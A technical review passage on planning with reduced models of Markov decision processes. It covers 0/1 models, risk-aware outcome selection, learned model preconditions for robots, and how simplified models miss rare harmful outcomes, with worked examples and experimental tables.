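A 0/1 model keeps either one outcome of an action or all of them. An action can lead to at most |S| states, so each state-action pair has at most |S| + 1 different options. A larger portfolio doesn't raise this limit, because some of its principles will then lead to the same option. For instance, the most likely outcome may also be the one that a heuristic ranks as best. If evaluating one option takes at most a time τ, the total time is on the order of |A| · |S|² · τ. The example needs at most 400 × 101 = 40,400 evaluations. Without the 0/1 restriction, a principle may keep any subset of the outcomes, so the bound grows with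 2 to the power |S|, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 states.

Even the lower figure is discouraging, because a computer can easily solve a full model with 100 states. Judging each pair separately can also give the wrong answer. In Pineda and Zilberstein's example of a choice between actions A and B, adding detail to either action alone changed nothing, but adding it to both lowered the real cost. A search that tests one pair at a time would add detail to neither.

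Finding a good selector can therefore take more work than solving the reduced model, and Saisubramanian and colleagues recommend approximate selectors based on heuristics or state features. They tested the framework on a sailing problem, using a 0/1 model that also adjusts each action's cost to account for the omitted outcomes. In most instances its plans were almost optimal, and planning remained much faster than with the full model.

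### When replanning does the harm

A heuristic needs a way to identify states where the model should include more detail. In *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein consider how dangerous it would be to stop and replan. Their example is a robot on a sidewalk next to a street. The robot has a 0.1 chance of sliding into the street at high speed and a 0.02 chance at low speed. If the reduced model omits the slide, the plan has no action for a robot in the street, so a robot that slides there has to stay in traffic while it computes a new plan. They also mention a self-driving car that misses its turn and has to replan in the middle of an intersection.

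The street is not a dead end, since the robot can drive back onto the sidewalk. Earlier work on replanning would therefore have counted the slide as harmless, because it delays the robot only a little. The new argument is that it matters where the delay happens. A racing car that stopped for lack of a plan lost only time, but on a busy street, stopping may be the most dangerous thing a robot can do.

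Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call replanning in such a state a negative side effect of the reduced model, a term they take from the AI safety literature. A function D marks the states concerned: D(s′) is true if it is risky for the agent to deliberate in s′. If θ′(s,a) is the set of outcomes that the reduced model M′ keeps for action a in state s, the set of negative side effects is

NSE(M′) = { s′ : T(s′|s,a) > 0, D(s′) is true, and s′ is not in θ′(s,a) }.

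This set contains every unsafe state that some action can lead to but that the model omits as an outcome of that action. It includes such states even when the agent would never choose the action. The full model omits nothing, so its set is empty. In their experiments, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein use a more practical measure, the number of times the agent actually enters an unsafe state with no action ready.

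The information behind D has to come from a user or designer, who names features that characterize unsafe states, such as "in the street" or "next to a wall". The program then applies these features to every state. If nobody names a feature for some danger, that danger won't lead the selector to add detail. *Adaptive Modeling for Risk-Aware Decision Making* (Saisubramanian, 2019), a thesis proposal on the same idea, likewise defines a risk-aware model as one that fully accounts for a known set of risks.

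This is a narrow use of the term "negative side effect". A later overview, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar), concentrates on effects that people discover only after a system is in use. For example, a self-driving car may splash pedestrians because nobody told it to slow down for puddles. The car's designers would first have to find the missing information. In the sidewalk example, the full model already contains the slide and a person has already marked the street as unsafe, so the planner only has to keep that information.

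The later overview also classifies side effects by severity, from mild to safety-critical, and by frequency. D records neither, since a state is either unsafe or not. A robot stopping on a quiet side street therefore counts the same as one stopping on a motorway.

### Why the detail belongs before the danger

The planner needs the full model in the states where an action can lead to an unsafe state. Using it only in the unsafe states themselves doesn't help. Suppose the planner has full detail for the street but keeps only the most likely outcome of each action on the sidewalk, where the robot starts to slide. The model then has no way to get from the sidewalk to the street, so a search that starts on the sidewalk never reaches the street and never computes an action for it.

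To see what the detail changes, suppose that one stretch of sidewalk costs 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed, and that a slide adds 3 for the way back. With the full model on the sidewalk, the two speeds cost

High speed: 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.30

Low speed: 2 + 0.02 × 3 = 2.06

The robot still drives fast, as it would if the model left out the slide. It still ends up in the street one time in ten. But the plan now includes an action for the street, so the robot can leave at once. By Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's measure, this plan has no negative side effects.

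If being in the street has its own cost, so that a slide adds 20 in total, high speed costs 3.0 and low speed costs 2.4, so the robot slows down. The two speeds cost the same when a slide adds 12.5. Keeping an outcome in the model therefore always prepares the agent for it, but the agent only avoids it if the cost function reflects the harm. If someone marks the street as unsafe but forgets to give it a high cost, the robot will be prepared for slides but will still slide often.

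Modeling the sidewalk in detail also improves earlier decisions. When choosing between the sidewalk and a footpath, the planner uses the value of the sidewalk, which now includes the risk of sliding. It can take that risk into account even if it models the approach to both routes with a single outcome per action.

Unsafe states can need detail too if one of them leads to another. For example, the robot may fail to get over the kerb on its way out of the street and roll into the next lane. If the model assumes that it always gets over the kerb, the robot has no planned action for the next lane and has to replan in traffic.

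An exception bound of 1 would also cover a single slide, unless a harmless wheel slip a moment earlier had used up the exception. A 0/1 model keeps the slide however many other things have gone wrong, but in states where the selector has chosen a single outcome, it ignores all the others.

### Estimating the danger from small samples

Searching all 0/1 models is too expensive, so Saisubramanian and Zilberstein estimate how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state and add detail where the estimate is high:

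1. Start random walks in the target problem. In each walk, the program takes random actions and stops after a fixed number of steps.
2. Use the parts of the problem found in this way as small sample problems, and solve each one with LAO*.
3. Use the features to identify the unsafe states in the samples, and compute the probability of reaching them.
4. In the target problem, use the full model in every state where the probability of reaching at least one unsafe state is 0.25 or more. In all other states, keep only the most likely outcome of each action.

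The program can also use small instances from the same domain instead of random walks. More samples and longer walks bring the estimates closer to the true probabilities but take longer to compute. Lowering the threshold gives more states full detail, so planning takes longer but the agent meets fewer unsafe states unprepared. The experiments used thirty samples and a threshold of 0.25. That threshold may be too high to catch rare harm, since it is above the 0.1 chance of a slide on one stretch of sidewalk.

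The published description doesn't specify which actions the probability in step 3 assumes, and this can matter a great deal. Suppose it assumes the policy LAO* found for the sample, and that a slide adds 20 to the cost. The optimal policy is to drive slowly, which leads into the street only 2% of the time. Because the estimate assumes slow driving, it is low, and the selector keeps a single outcome on the sidewalk. In the resulting model, the robot never slides and high speed looks best, so the real robot drives fast, slides 10% of the time and has no plan for the street. An estimate based on the most dangerous available action would avoid this problem but require full detail in more places.

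The selector also makes one choice for all the actions in a state, although the definition of a 0/1 model allows a separate choice for each action. If one action on the sidewalk is dangerous, the planner keeps all outcomes of every action there.

### Experiments on charging, racing and sailing

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein compared the 0/1 model with two models that use the same rule everywhere. One is most-likely-outcome determinization. The other, which they call M02, greedily selects two outcomes per action and does not plan for exceptions, so it is an M(2,0) reduction. They solved the determinizations with A*, a standard search algorithm for problems without uncertainty, and the other models with LAO*. All results are averages over 100 simulated trials, in three domains:

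- **Electric-vehicle charging.** A parked car can buy electricity from the grid, sell it back or do nothing. It has three speeds for charging and three for discharging, and it makes a decision every half hour for up to eight hours. The main uncertainty is when the owner will leave. In the model, the owner announces a departure with probability 0.2 between four and six hours after parking, and with probability 0.05 at other times. The researchers took charging schedules collected over four months in 2017 at an American university, grouped them by charge level on arrival and departure, and picked 25 representative cases. They combined these with four different reward functions.
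- **Racetrack.** This is a harder version of the earlier problem. The car slips with probability 0.1, and its acceleration is off by one unit with probability 0.2.
- **Sailing.** A boat crosses a grid to a goal in the opposite corner or in the middle. Its actions have certain effects, but the wind changes direction at random.

The table gives the average number of times the agent entered an unsafe state without an action to carry out. The charging results combine all 25 cases for each reward function.

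| Problem | 0/1 model | Two outcomes | Most likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging, reward function 1 | 0 | 7.16 | 12.91 |
| Charging, reward function 2 | 0 | 6.60 | 11.88 |
| Charging, reward function 3 | 0 | 8.24 | 19.42 |
| Charging, reward function 4 | 0 | 12.09 | 19.90 |
| Racetrack, Square-3 | 0.20 | 0 | 20.80 |
| Racetrack, Square-4 | 7.20 | 10.73 | 21.90 |
| Racetrack, Square-5 | 9.03 | 16.30 | 21.20 |
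| Racetrack, Ring-3 | 0 | 0 | 23.40 |
| Racetrack, Ring-5 | 17.00 | 11.58 | 26.20 |
| Racetrack, Ring-6 | 3.28 | 3.33 | 28.00 |
| Sailing, size 20, corner | 0 | 30.26 | 51.40 |
| Sailing, size 40, corner | 9.88 | 15.98 | 13.51 |
| Sailing, size 80, corner | 13.25 | 16.70 | 50.30 |
| Sailing, size 20, middle | 0.12 | 14.82 | 50.09 |
| Sailing, size 40, middle | 1.11 | 33.15 | 9.59 |
| Sailing, size 80, middle | 0 | 11.61 | 52.90 |

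The 0/1 model did better than determinization on every problem. It eliminated the side effects in the charging domain and in three of the other cases. But it still left the car unprepared 17 times per trial on Ring-5, and the boat about 13 times on one of the largest sailing grids. The selector evidently missed many states that needed detail in those two problems.

The two-outcome model did better than the 0/1 model on Square-3 and Ring-5. On Square-3 the difference was small, with no encounters per trial for the two-outcome model and 0.20 for the 0/1 model. On Ring-5, the 0/1 model had almost 50% more encounters. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein don't explain these results. One possible reason is that the two-outcome model keeps a second outcome in every state, including those where the estimated danger was just below 0.25 and the 0/1 model kept only one. This could protect the agent better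 than using full detail in poorly chosen states.

It can also make things worse. On both sailing grids of size 40, the two-outcome model had more side effects than determinization, and on the one with the goal in the middle it had more than three times as many.

The cost and time figures favour the 0/1 model more consistently. These are averages over the problems in each domain. Each cell gives the cost above that of an optimal plan, followed by the planning time saved compared with the full model, including time spent on replanning:

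| Domain | 0/1 model | Two outcomes | Most likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging | 8.3% (29.6%) | 35.5% (24.7%) | 33.6% (39.6%) |
| Racetrack | 6.7% (96.5%) | 16.8% (79.8%) | 33.3% (98.6%) |
| Sailing | 3.7% (86.0%) | 34.4% (66.8%) | 67.7% (90.6%) |

On individual problems, the two-outcome model had a lower cost than the 0/1 model only on Ring-6, where it exceeded the optimal cost by 6.4%, against 8.3% for the 0/1 model. On Ring-5 it had fewer side effects but a higher excess cost, at 30.5% against 17.2%. On Square-3 it had no side effects, but its plans cost 22.5% more than optimal, while those of the 0/1 model were within 0.3% of optimal. Cost alone would therefore have been a poor guide to safety on Ring-5 and Square-3.

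Saisubramanian and Zilberstein conclude that the 0/1 model doesn't significantly reduce the time savings. This is fair in comparison with the full model, but the 0/1 model can be much slower than determinization. On the size 20 sailing grid with the goal in the middle, determinization took 0.16% of the full model's time and the 0/1 model took 6.75%, about forty times as long. In the charging domain, the 0/1 model needed about 70% of the full model's time on average, so an operator who can wait might prefer to solve the full model.

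The experiments leave out a model with an exception bound of 1, which had done well on Pineda and Zilberstein's version of the racetrack. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement comes from choosing the right states and how much from preparing for exceptions at all.

The features that mark a state as unsafe are also very different from the dangers a robot faces in traffic. On the racetrack, they include hitting a wall, hitting a pothole and moving away from the goal. In the sailing domain, they are moving away from the goal and the angle between the boat's intended direction and the wind. In the charging domain, the risk is that the car can no longer reach the charge its owner wants before departure. A parked car can safely spend a few seconds on planning, whatever its charge level. The results show that the selector can reduce the number of unprepared encounters with states that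 have specified features, but they give less evidence about states in which a delay would cause serious harm.

### Measuring the impact of the omitted outcomes

Also in 2019, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein presented a different heuristic for 0/1 models in *Adaptive Outcome Selection for Planning With Reduced Models*. According to the abstract in *Research*, a publication list from Zilberstein's group at the University of Massachusetts, they measure a model's "reduction impact" from the values of the outcomes it leaves out, and use it to decide where to switch from a deterministic model to the full one.

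The delivery robot's ramp illustrates why values are useful. The robot slides with probability 0.1. Reaching the hall leaves a remaining cost of 2, while the side corridor leaves 12 and the foot of the staircase has the capped cost of 500. One simple way to calculate the impact of leaving out the slide is to multiply its probability by the extra cost:

Slide into the side corridor: 0.1 × (12 − 2) = 1.0

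Slide down the staircase: 0.1 × (500 − 2) = 49.8

A rule based on this impact can keep the second slide and drop the first, even though they are equally likely. Nobody has to mark the staircase as unsafe, but someone still has to choose the costs.

Computing the exact values also requires solving the full model, which a reduced model is supposed to avoid. On a large problem, the planner has to rely on estimates. If the estimates come from small samples that contain no staircase, the impact of the slide will look small.

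The abstract presents the measure as a heuristic and doesn't describe a classifier trained on examples. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein tested the approach in three domains, again including electric-vehicle charging with data from a university campus. They say the 0/1 model is more accurate in selected states without significantly reducing the time savings.

Zilberstein's group has since applied selective detail to another simplification, which merges similar states instead of dropping outcomes. Nashed, Svegliato and colleagues (2021) merge states where details don't matter and keep the original states where they do. In the summary in UMass' *Research*, they report near-optimal solutions to large problems in minutes rather than hours. A 2022 follow-up trained a neural network by trial and error (deep reinforcement learning) to choose between different ways of merging states while the system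 is running. The network bases its choice on easily computed summaries of the problem's rewards and of how its states connect. On a standard test domain, it did better than several simpler methods, including a strong hand-designed rule.

In both 0/1 approaches from 2019, the selector uses information that people have already put into the problem, either features of unsafe states or costs, to compute where detail is needed. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein propose learning the risks as future work. They suggest generating sample problems and training simple statistical models on them, such as regression or a decision stump, which classifies a state by a single feature. Alternatively, a program could infer which states are unsafe for replanning from people's demonstrations of the task. They also want to train a classifier to tell harmful side effects from harmless ones, since a robot has no reason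 to avoid replanning in an empty corridor.

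## Learning from execution where a simple model is wrong

The selectors described so far choose which parts of a full model to keep, so they need a full model with the right outcomes and probabilities. Robot builders often don't have one. They usually can't specify the probability that a rope will snag on a bracket, for example, and a physics simulator may be both slow and wrong. Some robotics researchers therefore start with a simple model, let the robot carry out plans made with it, and compare each predicted state with the state that followed. A learning algorithm then learns from these comparisons in which states and for which actions a planner can rely on the simple model.

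Like a determinization, a simple model usually predicts one result for each action. But the simple model leaves out physical detail, so there may be no list of omitted outcomes for a planner to put back.

### A classifier for rope handling

*Learning When to Trust a Dynamics Model* (McConachie, Power and colleagues, 2020) describes an early example, in which two grippers hold the ends of a rope and have to carry it past hooks and through narrow slits. Simulating the whole rope during planning would take too long, so the planner tracks only a "virtual elastic band", the shortest path through the rope from one gripper to the other. The band shows when the grippers are about to overstretch the rope, but it has no slack, so the planner can't predict that a hanging loop will catch on a hook.

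McConachie and colleagues generated 4,190 plans for a scene with one hook and carried them out in a simulator, which stood in for the real world. This produced 562,177 transitions. They labeled a transition reliable if the predicted and actual bands were close both before and after it. Once the bands had diverged, they labeled the rest of the plan unreliable. 32% of the transitions were labeled unreliable.

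A neural network then learned to predict the label from a three-dimensional grid showing the nearby obstacles and the band before and after the move. It correctly labeled 91% of the transitions held back for validation.

The planner builds a route by trying out random movements. It accepts every transition that the classifier calls reliable, and accepts an unreliable one with probability

e^(−k · p),

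where p is the classifier's validation accuracy and k is a constant set by hand (not the exception bound). With k = 10 and p = 0.91, this is about one in 9,000. When McConachie and colleagues ruled out unreliable transitions completely, the planner had no way to leave some starting positions.

They tested 30 plans for each combination of scene and rope length:

| Scene | Successes without classifier | Successes with classifier | Planning time without (s) | Planning time with (s) |
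|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hook, four rope lengths | 79 of 120 | 115 of 120 | 0.6 to 12.4 | 14.6 to 51.9 |
| Several hooks and two slits | 9 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 11.5 | 44.1 |
| A hook close to a slit | 0 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 3.7 | 28.7 |
| Engine with two hooks | 1 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

All the training data came from the one-hook scene with a single rope length, so the classifier evidently learned something that carries over to other scenes. But the plans for the engine still failed two times out of three.

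Because the labels marked everything after a divergence as unreliable, the classifier also learned that contact with objects is usually unreliable, and the planner avoided touching anything. McConachie and colleagues point out that many rope tasks require contact.

They illustrate a more basic limit with a car whose simple model records its position but not its speed. The same turn succeeds at low speed and hits an obstacle at high speed, so the training data contain the same transition with both labels. Random outcomes cause the same problem. A model of the ledge robot that predicts that every step succeeds is right 80% of the time. A classifier that gives the more common label would therefore label the step reliable, although one step in twenty ends in a fall.

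### Predicting the size of the error

LaGrassa and Kroemer (2022), in *Learning Model Preconditions for Planning with Multiple Models*, replaced the yes-or-no label with a distance. Their model deviation estimators predict how far the real result of an action will be from a given model's prediction. The model's "precondition" is the set of states and actions where the predicted deviation d̂ is below a limit:

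pre(M) = { (s, a) : d̂(s, a) < d_max }.

One advantage is that different tasks can use different limits. LaGrassa and Kroemer allowed 8 cm for dropping a steel rod into a box and 5 cm for dropping it into a partly closed drawer.

Their robot arm had three models. One moves the rod as if it were glued to the gripper, another moves only the drawer, and a physics simulator covers both. The training data came from the real robot, which made 26 trajectories for the box task and 17 for the drawer task. LaGrassa and Kroemer enlarged this small dataset by swapping the positions of the two rods and adding random noise. They trained a neural network for each combination of skill and model to minimize

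3 · max(0, d − d̂)² + max(0, d̂ − d)²,

where d is the measured deviation. Underestimates count three times as much as overestimates because an overestimate only makes the planner too cautious, while an underestimate can make a plan fail. The average measured deviations, in centimetres, were:

| Skill | Rod model | Drawer model | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the rod | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.7 |
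| Lift and drop it | 8.3 | 11.6 | 11.0 |
| Open the drawer | 16.0 | 2.1 | 7.0 |

For every skill, at least one simple model was more accurate on average than the simulator. This can't happen with a 0/1 reduced model, where the detailed option is correct by definition. The simulator is still useful because it can predict that a rod held by one end will pivot in the gripper, which neither simple model can.

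During planning, the robot uses the fastest model whose precondition holds for the action. If no model qualifies, the planner treats the action as impossible. It also postpones actions that need the simulator while actions with faster models look promising. Planning took an average of 0.40 seconds for the box and 3.69 seconds for the drawer across the plans found from ten starting positions, compared with 31.23 and 103.34 seconds using only the simulator.

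The rod model alone was even faster for the box, at 0.19 seconds, but its plans often failed. The top-ranked plans tended to grip the rod by its end, and the rod then pivoted and fell. Plans made with the learned preconditions or the simulator were much more reliable in the real world.

LaGrassa and Kroemer prove that a plan is within a fixed factor of optimal. With their settings, that factor is 50 for the box and 100 for the drawer. The proof assumes that the preconditions are correct, which is not guaranteed.

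A predicted distance can also hide a rare disaster. Suppose a fall leaves the ledge robot 200 cm from where the model put it, and the model is otherwise exact. If falls have probability p, the prediction that minimizes the training loss is

d̂ = 3p × 200 / (1 + 2p).

For p = 0.05 this is 27 cm, so a limit of 3 cm rejects the model. For p = 0.001 it is 0.6 cm, and the model passes. It reaches the limit at about p = 0.005. A harmless 200 cm slide along a corridor would give the same figures, since distance doesn't measure harm. LaGrassa and Kroemer plan to look for a better measure, because two states can be close together and still lead to very different results if an object is touching something in only one of them.

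Collecting data on a real robot is expensive, so *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Model Preconditions for Inaccurate Dynamics Models* (LaGrassa, Lee and Kroemer, 2024) studies how to choose the most informative trajectories. The paper reports an improvement of about 80% after four real-world trajectories.

### Avoiding a region or modelling it in more detail

The rope planner avoids regions where its model is unreliable, while LaGrassa and Kroemer's planner first looks for a better model. A planner that avoids the ledge takes the safe detour no matter how rare falls are. One with a better model takes the detour only when falls are common enough to justify it.

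A planner can often avoid actions where its model is wrong with little loss of efficiency, and it doesn't need a better model to do so. In *ActivePusher* (2025), a robot that pushes objects succeeds more often when its planner favours actions for which the learned model is confident, although the paths are about 9% to 13% longer.

*Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (2020) introduced CMAX, an algorithm that learns during execution what a robot should avoid. Whenever an action has a result the model didn't predict, CMAX raises the cost of that transition and replans. Ordinary actions cost at most 1, and the penalty equals the number of states, so any route without known errors has a lower total cost than one that includes a known error. The robot is guaranteed to reach the goal if there is always a route without known errors.

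Sometimes it doesn't. Vemula, Bagnell and Likhachev (2020), in *CMAX++*, give the example of a robot that has to lift a heavy dumbbell that its model treats as light. Every way of lifting it contradicts the model, so CMAX penalizes them all and the robot may stop lifting. CMAX++ keeps the wrong model but learns from experience what each badly predicted action costs:

Q(s,a) = C(s,a) + V(s′),

where s′ is the state that actually followed. The planner can then use the action without being able to predict its result.

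Learning these costs can take many attempts, so an adaptive version starts by avoiding places where the model is wrong. It keeps avoiding them while the estimated cost of doing so is at most α times the CMAX++ estimate, and α falls towards 1 as the robot repeats the task. If going round an icy patch costs 30 and crossing it costs 20, the robot goes round when α = 2 and crosses when α = 1.2.

Both algorithms assume that an action always has the same result in the same state, so a single unexpected result proves the model wrong. When outcomes are random, one success proves very little. Trying an action is also a poor way to learn its cost if the action might destroy the robot.

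If a correct detailed model exists, the planner can use it only where it is needed. *Solving Markov Decision Processes with Partial State Abstractions*, by Nashed, Svegliato and colleagues, gives the example of a satellite that photographs points on Earth. Its planner merges 45,927 states into 672. Each time the satellite enters a new merged state, the planner splits that one, and possibly a few others, back into the original states. In this example, solving each resulting mix of merged and original states takes less than 1% of the time needed to solve the full model.

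The robot should therefore avoid the region where the simple model is untrusted if a trusted route is only slightly worse, or if no better model is available and a mistake would be hard to undo. A more detailed model is worth the extra computation if every route crosses that region, or if the detour would be much worse. The robot can also use the simple model everywhere and replan to correct the model's errors, as in *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026), but this works only if it can recover from those errors.

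### Recent work on choosing detail by state

The clearest recent results come from robot navigation. *Adaptive Dynamics Planning for Robot Navigation* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses a planner that simulates many possible movements over the next few seconds and picks commands from the best ones. Short time steps make the forecast more accurate but take more computation. An earlier method, DDP, uses a fixed schedule in which the first step lasts about 0.01 seconds and the last about 0.17. The new method, ADP, uses reinforcement learning to choose the length of the forecast, the number of steps and their spacing. It chooses them from the current laser scan, the robot's speed, the direction of the goal and the previous setting.

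On the 50 hardest test courses, the complete navigation system reached the goal in 95.8% of runs with ADP and 79.6% with DDP. Counting each failure as 50 seconds, the average time was 14.9 seconds with ADP and 21.3 with DDP. ADP also helped simpler planners. For one of them, tested on 225 courses at a top speed of 2 metres per second, the collision rate fell from 17.6% to 0.3%, but timeouts rose from 0 to 6.4% of runs.

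These figures measure what happened to the robot, as do the training rewards, which credit progress and penalise collisions, delay and driving too close to obstacles. Such measures are more relevant to safety than a prediction error in centimetres. But Lu and colleagues ran each simulated course 20 times and discarded the five best and five worst runs, so a robot that crashed in a quarter of its runs on every course could still score 100%. In tests with a physical robot, the complete system succeeded in all eight runs with either method, but eight runs are too few to reveal rare failures. ADP cut the average time in these tests from 90 to 65 seconds.

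*Time-critical and confidence-based abstraction dropping methods* (Schmöcker, Kampmann and Dockhorn, 2025) presents two methods for deciding when a planner should stop merging similar states in its search tree. OGA-CAD decides at each node, based on whether merging still helps to estimate the values of actions there. OGA-IAAD stops merging throughout the tree when it finds little to merge. On an Earth-observation problem, OGA-IAAD cut the time per decision from 185 to 127 milliseconds with no loss of reward. On the triangle tireworld, it changed neither the time nor the reward.

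In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model from experience and practises in it. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) stops this simulated practice where the model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also confines practice to a "sufficiently certain" set of states, and checks whether the model is accurate there. In its cart-pole test, a state counted as accurately modelled if the error in predicting the next state, averaged over 32 random actions, was below 0.01. Every state in the certain set met this standard at all five stages of training that the researchers examined. The set was smaller than it needed to be, but it grew as the agent collected data.

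An average over actions can still hide a large error on one of them. If the model is off by 0.3 for one action and exact for the other 31, the average error is 0.0094, which passes. Small errors can also build up over several steps. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) compares models by having each choose among 300 sequences of five actions. Models with similar one-step errors differed substantially in how far their choices fell short of the best available sequence.

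*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) therefore measures the deviation over a whole trajectory. It uses trial runs on the real system to calculate a margin that will contain the deviation on a new problem of the same kind with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Planning with this margin substantially raised the share of tasks completed. But at 95%, the robot may still leave the margin on one problem in twenty, and the guarantee doesn't limit how far it then strays or how much harm it does.

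## How well learned selection captures rare harmful outcomes

A plan can fail to account for a rare harm for several reasons. The people who built the model may have left it out, or the problems and samples that a learning program works from may not contain it. The exception bound can also exclude it, and its share of the average cost can be too small to change a decision.

Leaving a harmful outcome out of the model does more damage than you would expect from its probability, because a planner searches for the plan with the lowest predicted cost. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of the risks of planning with learned models, this search favours actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a robot has ten routes. Nine are safe and have a cost of 20, and the tenth crosses a ledge and has a cost of 19 if the robot doesn't fall. If the model leaves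 out the fall, the robot takes the ledge on every trip, whereas a robot choosing at random would take it on about one trip in ten.

### Harmless exceptions use up the counter

Suppose the ledge robot has to cross ten positions, with the same probabilities as before: 0.80 for moving ahead, 0.15 for a stall and 0.05 for a fall. A stall leaves the robot where it is, so it gets past each position without falling with probability 0.80 / 0.85 ≈ 0.941. The true chance of a fall somewhere on the ledge is therefore

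1 − (0.80 / 0.85)¹⁰ ≈ 0.45.

In the reduction with l = 1 and k = 1, stalls and falls are both exceptions, and the plan allows for only one of them. At least one exception occurs with probability 1 − 0.80¹⁰ ≈ 0.89. Stalls are three times as likely as falls, so only a quarter of first exceptions are falls, and the chance of a fall in the model is

0.25 × 0.89 ≈ 0.22.

In the other three quarters of cases, the first exception is a stall. The counter is then at 0, and the model contains no falls for the rest of the ledge. Other reductions give these figures:

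| Model | Primary outcomes | Chance of a fall in the model |
|---|---|---|
| l = 1, k = 0 | Moving ahead | 0% |
| l = 1, k = 1 | Moving ahead | 22% |
| l = 1, k = 2 | Moving ahead | 35% |
| l = 1, k = 3 | Moving ahead | 41% |
| l = 2, k = 1 | Moving ahead, stalling | 45% |
| Full model | All | 45% |

With stalling made primary, the model includes the whole risk.

With l = 1, the missing risk can change the robot's decision before anything has gone wrong. With D = 500, the true expected cost of crossing is 236, but it is only 121 in the model with l = 1 and k = 1. If a safe detour costs 150 and starts before the ledge, the robot crosses instead of taking the detour.

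With k = 1, the model includes any single exception at its true probability, however rare, and replanning after a stall restores the counter. But by then the robot is already on the ledge. The new plan comes from the same model, in which the rest of the crossing costs at most 121 and going back for the detour costs more than 150. The robot therefore carries on, and its real chance of falling is still 45%.

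Making the fall rarer barely changes the share of the risk that the model misses. If a fall has a probability of 0.001 per step and a stall still has 0.15, the true chance of falling on the ledge is 1.17%, and the model with l = 1 and k = 1 gives 0.53%. The length of the trip matters more. On a ledge of 100 positions, the true chance is 11%, but the model's estimate can't exceed the probability that the first exception is a fall, which is 0.001 / 0.151 ≈ 0.66%.

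A model that allows only one exception (k = 1) leaves out any harm that needs two. Suppose a robot rolls into a road only if its brake fails (5% probability) and a wheel then slips (also 5%). The probability of both is 0.25%, but the model treats it as 0%.

A learning program could learn to make stalls primary, because it evaluates models by how the agent actually performs. However, Pineda and Zilberstein ran both of their learning programs with k = 0, which allows no exceptions, so the programs could not learn which harmless outcomes would waste exceptions. They then used the chosen outcomes with bounds of up to 3.

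### A rare harm adds little to an average cost

A catastrophe with a probability of 0.001 and a capped cost of 500 adds about 0.5 to the expected cost of a trip. On the larger racetrack, where an optimal trip to the first goal takes about 16 moves, that would raise the expected cost by 3%.

Suppose someone added fatal crashes to that racetrack, capped the cost at 500, and used GREEDY-LEARN to choose the outcomes. If its tolerance allows the cost to rise by 5%, as Pineda and Zilberstein probably intended, GREEDY-LEARN could accept a model whose plan kills the driver on one trip in 600. If the tolerance allows a rise of 105%, as the pseudocode implies, it could accept one fatal trip in 29.

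The same thing happens in planners that don't use reduced models. Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, describe a planner that works with a neural network's predictions of what will follow each action. It judges a plan by the expected time to reach the goal, and an agent that can no longer reach the goal gets the full length of the episode, which plays the part of D. In one of their examples, the direct way to the goal takes 10 steps and crosses thin ice, the safe way takes 20, and an episode lasts 50. If the agent falls through with probability p, the direct way takes

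10 + 40p

steps on average. At p = 0.5 this is 30, so the agent goes round. The two routes tie at p = 0.25, and at p = 0.01 the direct way takes only 10.4. By this measure, an agent with perfect knowledge should walk onto the ice whenever the chance of falling through is below a quarter.

Chowdhury and colleagues also prove that a planner can lose time if it uses only the average of the outcomes. They construct two problems with the same averages, only one of which has an irreversible outcome. The planner behaves the same way in both, and its combined loss is at least p(L − T)/2, rounded down, where L is the length of an episode and T is the length of the direct way. In the ice example, this lower bound is 10 steps at p = 0.5 and 0 at p = 0.01. The theorem is a strong argument against averaging outcomes when the harm is common, but in this example it provides no argument when the harm is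 rare.

One could argue that these risks are acceptable. If losing the robot is as bad as 500 extra moves, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing it is as bad as 0.5 extra moves, so a planner wastes time if it avoids that chance with a detour that takes 9 more moves than the ledge. Someone who thinks the detour is justified would have to set D, the penalty for losing the robot, above 9,000.

This is correct, but few people can say whether they value a robot at 500 moves or 9,000. LEARNING-DET doesn't need this value because it compares success rates before costs, which is the best protection against rare harm in the two learning programs. But it estimates success rates by simulation, and it needs about 3,000 simulated trips for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that happens once in a thousand trips. GREEDY-LEARN avoids this problem by calculating the average cost exactly, but it doesn't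 use success rates.

### Small training problems may not contain the harm

In the second racetrack experiment, the training track had 1,367 states and the test track had 34,897. Suppose 10 states on the test track had an oil patch that could send the car off the road. If oil patches were equally common on the training track, it would have 0.39 of them on average and a 68% chance of having none.

Training may include an outcome but not the harm it can cause. For example, a robot might practise in a building without stairs, where an occasional stumble only delays it by a second or two. LEARNING-DET correctly learns that stumbling doesn't matter in that building and drops it from the model. Because it makes one choice for each type of action, the model still leaves out stumbling when the robot uses it in a building with a staircase, where a stumble could cause a fall.

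A harm can also be present in the small problem but too rare to appear in the simulations. On the smallest map of the triangle tireworld, the direct route has one stop without a spare tyre. If the chance of a flat were 0.001 and LEARNING-DET simulated 50 trips with each model, there would be a 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 95% chance that all 50 trips planned with the "never flat" model would succeed. The two models would then tie on success, and LEARNING-DET would pick "never flat" because its route is shorter. On the map of size 10, which has 19 such stops, this choice would strand the car on 1.9% of trips.

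With the real probabilities, the tireworld is the best example of learning the right outcomes to keep from a small problem. Flat tires are so common that a few simulated trips reveal the danger, which has the same cause on every map. But Saisubramanian and colleagues, who proposed portfolios of reduced models, warn that it is hard to tell which selection principle will work well across all the problems in a domain.

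One remedy is to choose a training problem that contains the harm, rather than choosing one for its small size. A robot's designers could include a staircase in an otherwise tiny training building. They could also train on several problems and keep an outcome if dropping it does serious damage in any of them. Both approaches require the designers to know about staircases beforehand.

### Thresholds and samples

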